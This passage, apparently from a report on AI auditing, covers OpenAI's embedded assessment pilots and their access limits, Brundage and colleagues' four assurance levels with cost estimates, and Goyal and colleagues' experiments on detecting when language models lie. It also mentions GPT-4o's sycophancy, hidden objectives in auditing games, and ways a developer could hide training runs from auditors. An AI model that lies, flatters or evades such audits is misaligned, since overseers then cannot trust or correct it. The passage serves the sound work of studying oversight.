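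| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Many rollouts, raw reasoning and safety case documents | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's access is the closest to what an auditor of training records would need. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and can compare the model's behavior with the data and interventions that might explain it. Goodfire's role seems more like a specialist supplier's, since it will help OpenAI debug its models, although it also plans to publish its findings.

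Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest public account of its terms of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

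The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter most. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI used internally but had not released, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Researchers have criticised the programme for falling short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

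The lack of access to Slack is a serious gap because OpenAI's staff reportedly discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy there. Von Arx says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI's own *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment.

Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much about it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. The blogger thezvi agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible. Both the criticism and the welcome seem right, because the four assessments should produce much better evidence than the system cards alone, but OpenAI could still keep the most awkward records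 from the assessors.

### Access at each level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence such access can support. Each level includes the access from the levels below. The costs are their own estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | Training records an auditor would see | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several checkpoints or variants, through an interface for prompts; written statements about training | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
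| 2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs, compute allocation records, parts of the training data, decision records | Months at least | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models' internals, the training data, detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin, internal safety messages | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs from all the developer's infrastructure, backed by checks of the hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

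At level 1, the auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can't tell from such an audit whether the written description of training is true.

Training records become important at level 2, where the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, compares written policies with decision records, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks could expose carelessness or cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative, so a developer could hide an undeclared run by leaving that run's logs out of the files it offers for sampling.

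An auditor at level 3 could examine any system or decision and would follow major runs as they happened. This should catch most concealment, including large undeclared runs if the records of compute use are good enough. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a rich and determined developer is trying to cheat, such as audits under a treaty between the United States and China. It would involve several independent teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

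A frontier developer can afford the lower levels. At the $2 per GPU hour assumed earlier, a level 1 audit would cost about 1% as much as the compute for the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model, and a $1 million level 2 audit about 2%. For Apertus 70B, the figures would be 2.5–5% and 8%, which is harder for a public project to justify, although much of the evidence for Apertus is already public.

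The July inquiry had features of more than one level on this scale. It was shorter than a level 1 audit and the researchers couldn't prompt the main model, but they read internal records that a level 1 auditor might never see. Apollo's assessment is closer to level 2 for the one question it covers. Level 3 requires the authority to look anywhere, which none of OpenAI's assessors appears to have.

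Brundage and colleagues also propose that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. The audit report might say that the auditor could not confirm the developer's claim because the developer had refused to show the log. This would penalize refusal without forcing the developer to reveal anything. To be fair to the developer, someone independent would have to decide whether its reason was adequate.

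### When more access helps

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor should always ask for as much access as possible to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying each network's size, how much of the model it could see, and how many queries or recorded answers it had.

The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than access to the classifier's internals. This makes sense, because the answer depends only on the classifier's outputs.

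In the second task, the developer cheated by sometimes reporting the classifier's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many it saw. It did better when it could see the raw score behind each answer, and better still with access to internal layers, which are harder to fake consistently.

In the third task, the auditor had to tell when a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how often the auditor rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

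| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 recorded answers, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 recorded answers, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 recorded answers, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Seeing one layer therefore raised the score slightly more than having 30 times as many answers did, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With all the layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on, and for some kinds more access made the result worse. The auditor had probably learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

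Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers could sometimes trade one resource for another. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals might instead offer more queries or computing power. That could be a good trade for the first task but would be useless for the second.

They did not test access to training data, logs or documentation, which they leave for later work. Their results can't show how useful a scheduler log or a data manifest is to an auditor, or what could replace it. The best available evidence comes from the auditing games, in which access to training data seemed to help teams find a hidden objective. Researchers could extend the experiment by planting a false claim about a model's training and giving different teams the finished model, the logs, the data or all three. Until someone does this, auditors have to choose what to request by working out which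 records would look different if the developer's claim were false.
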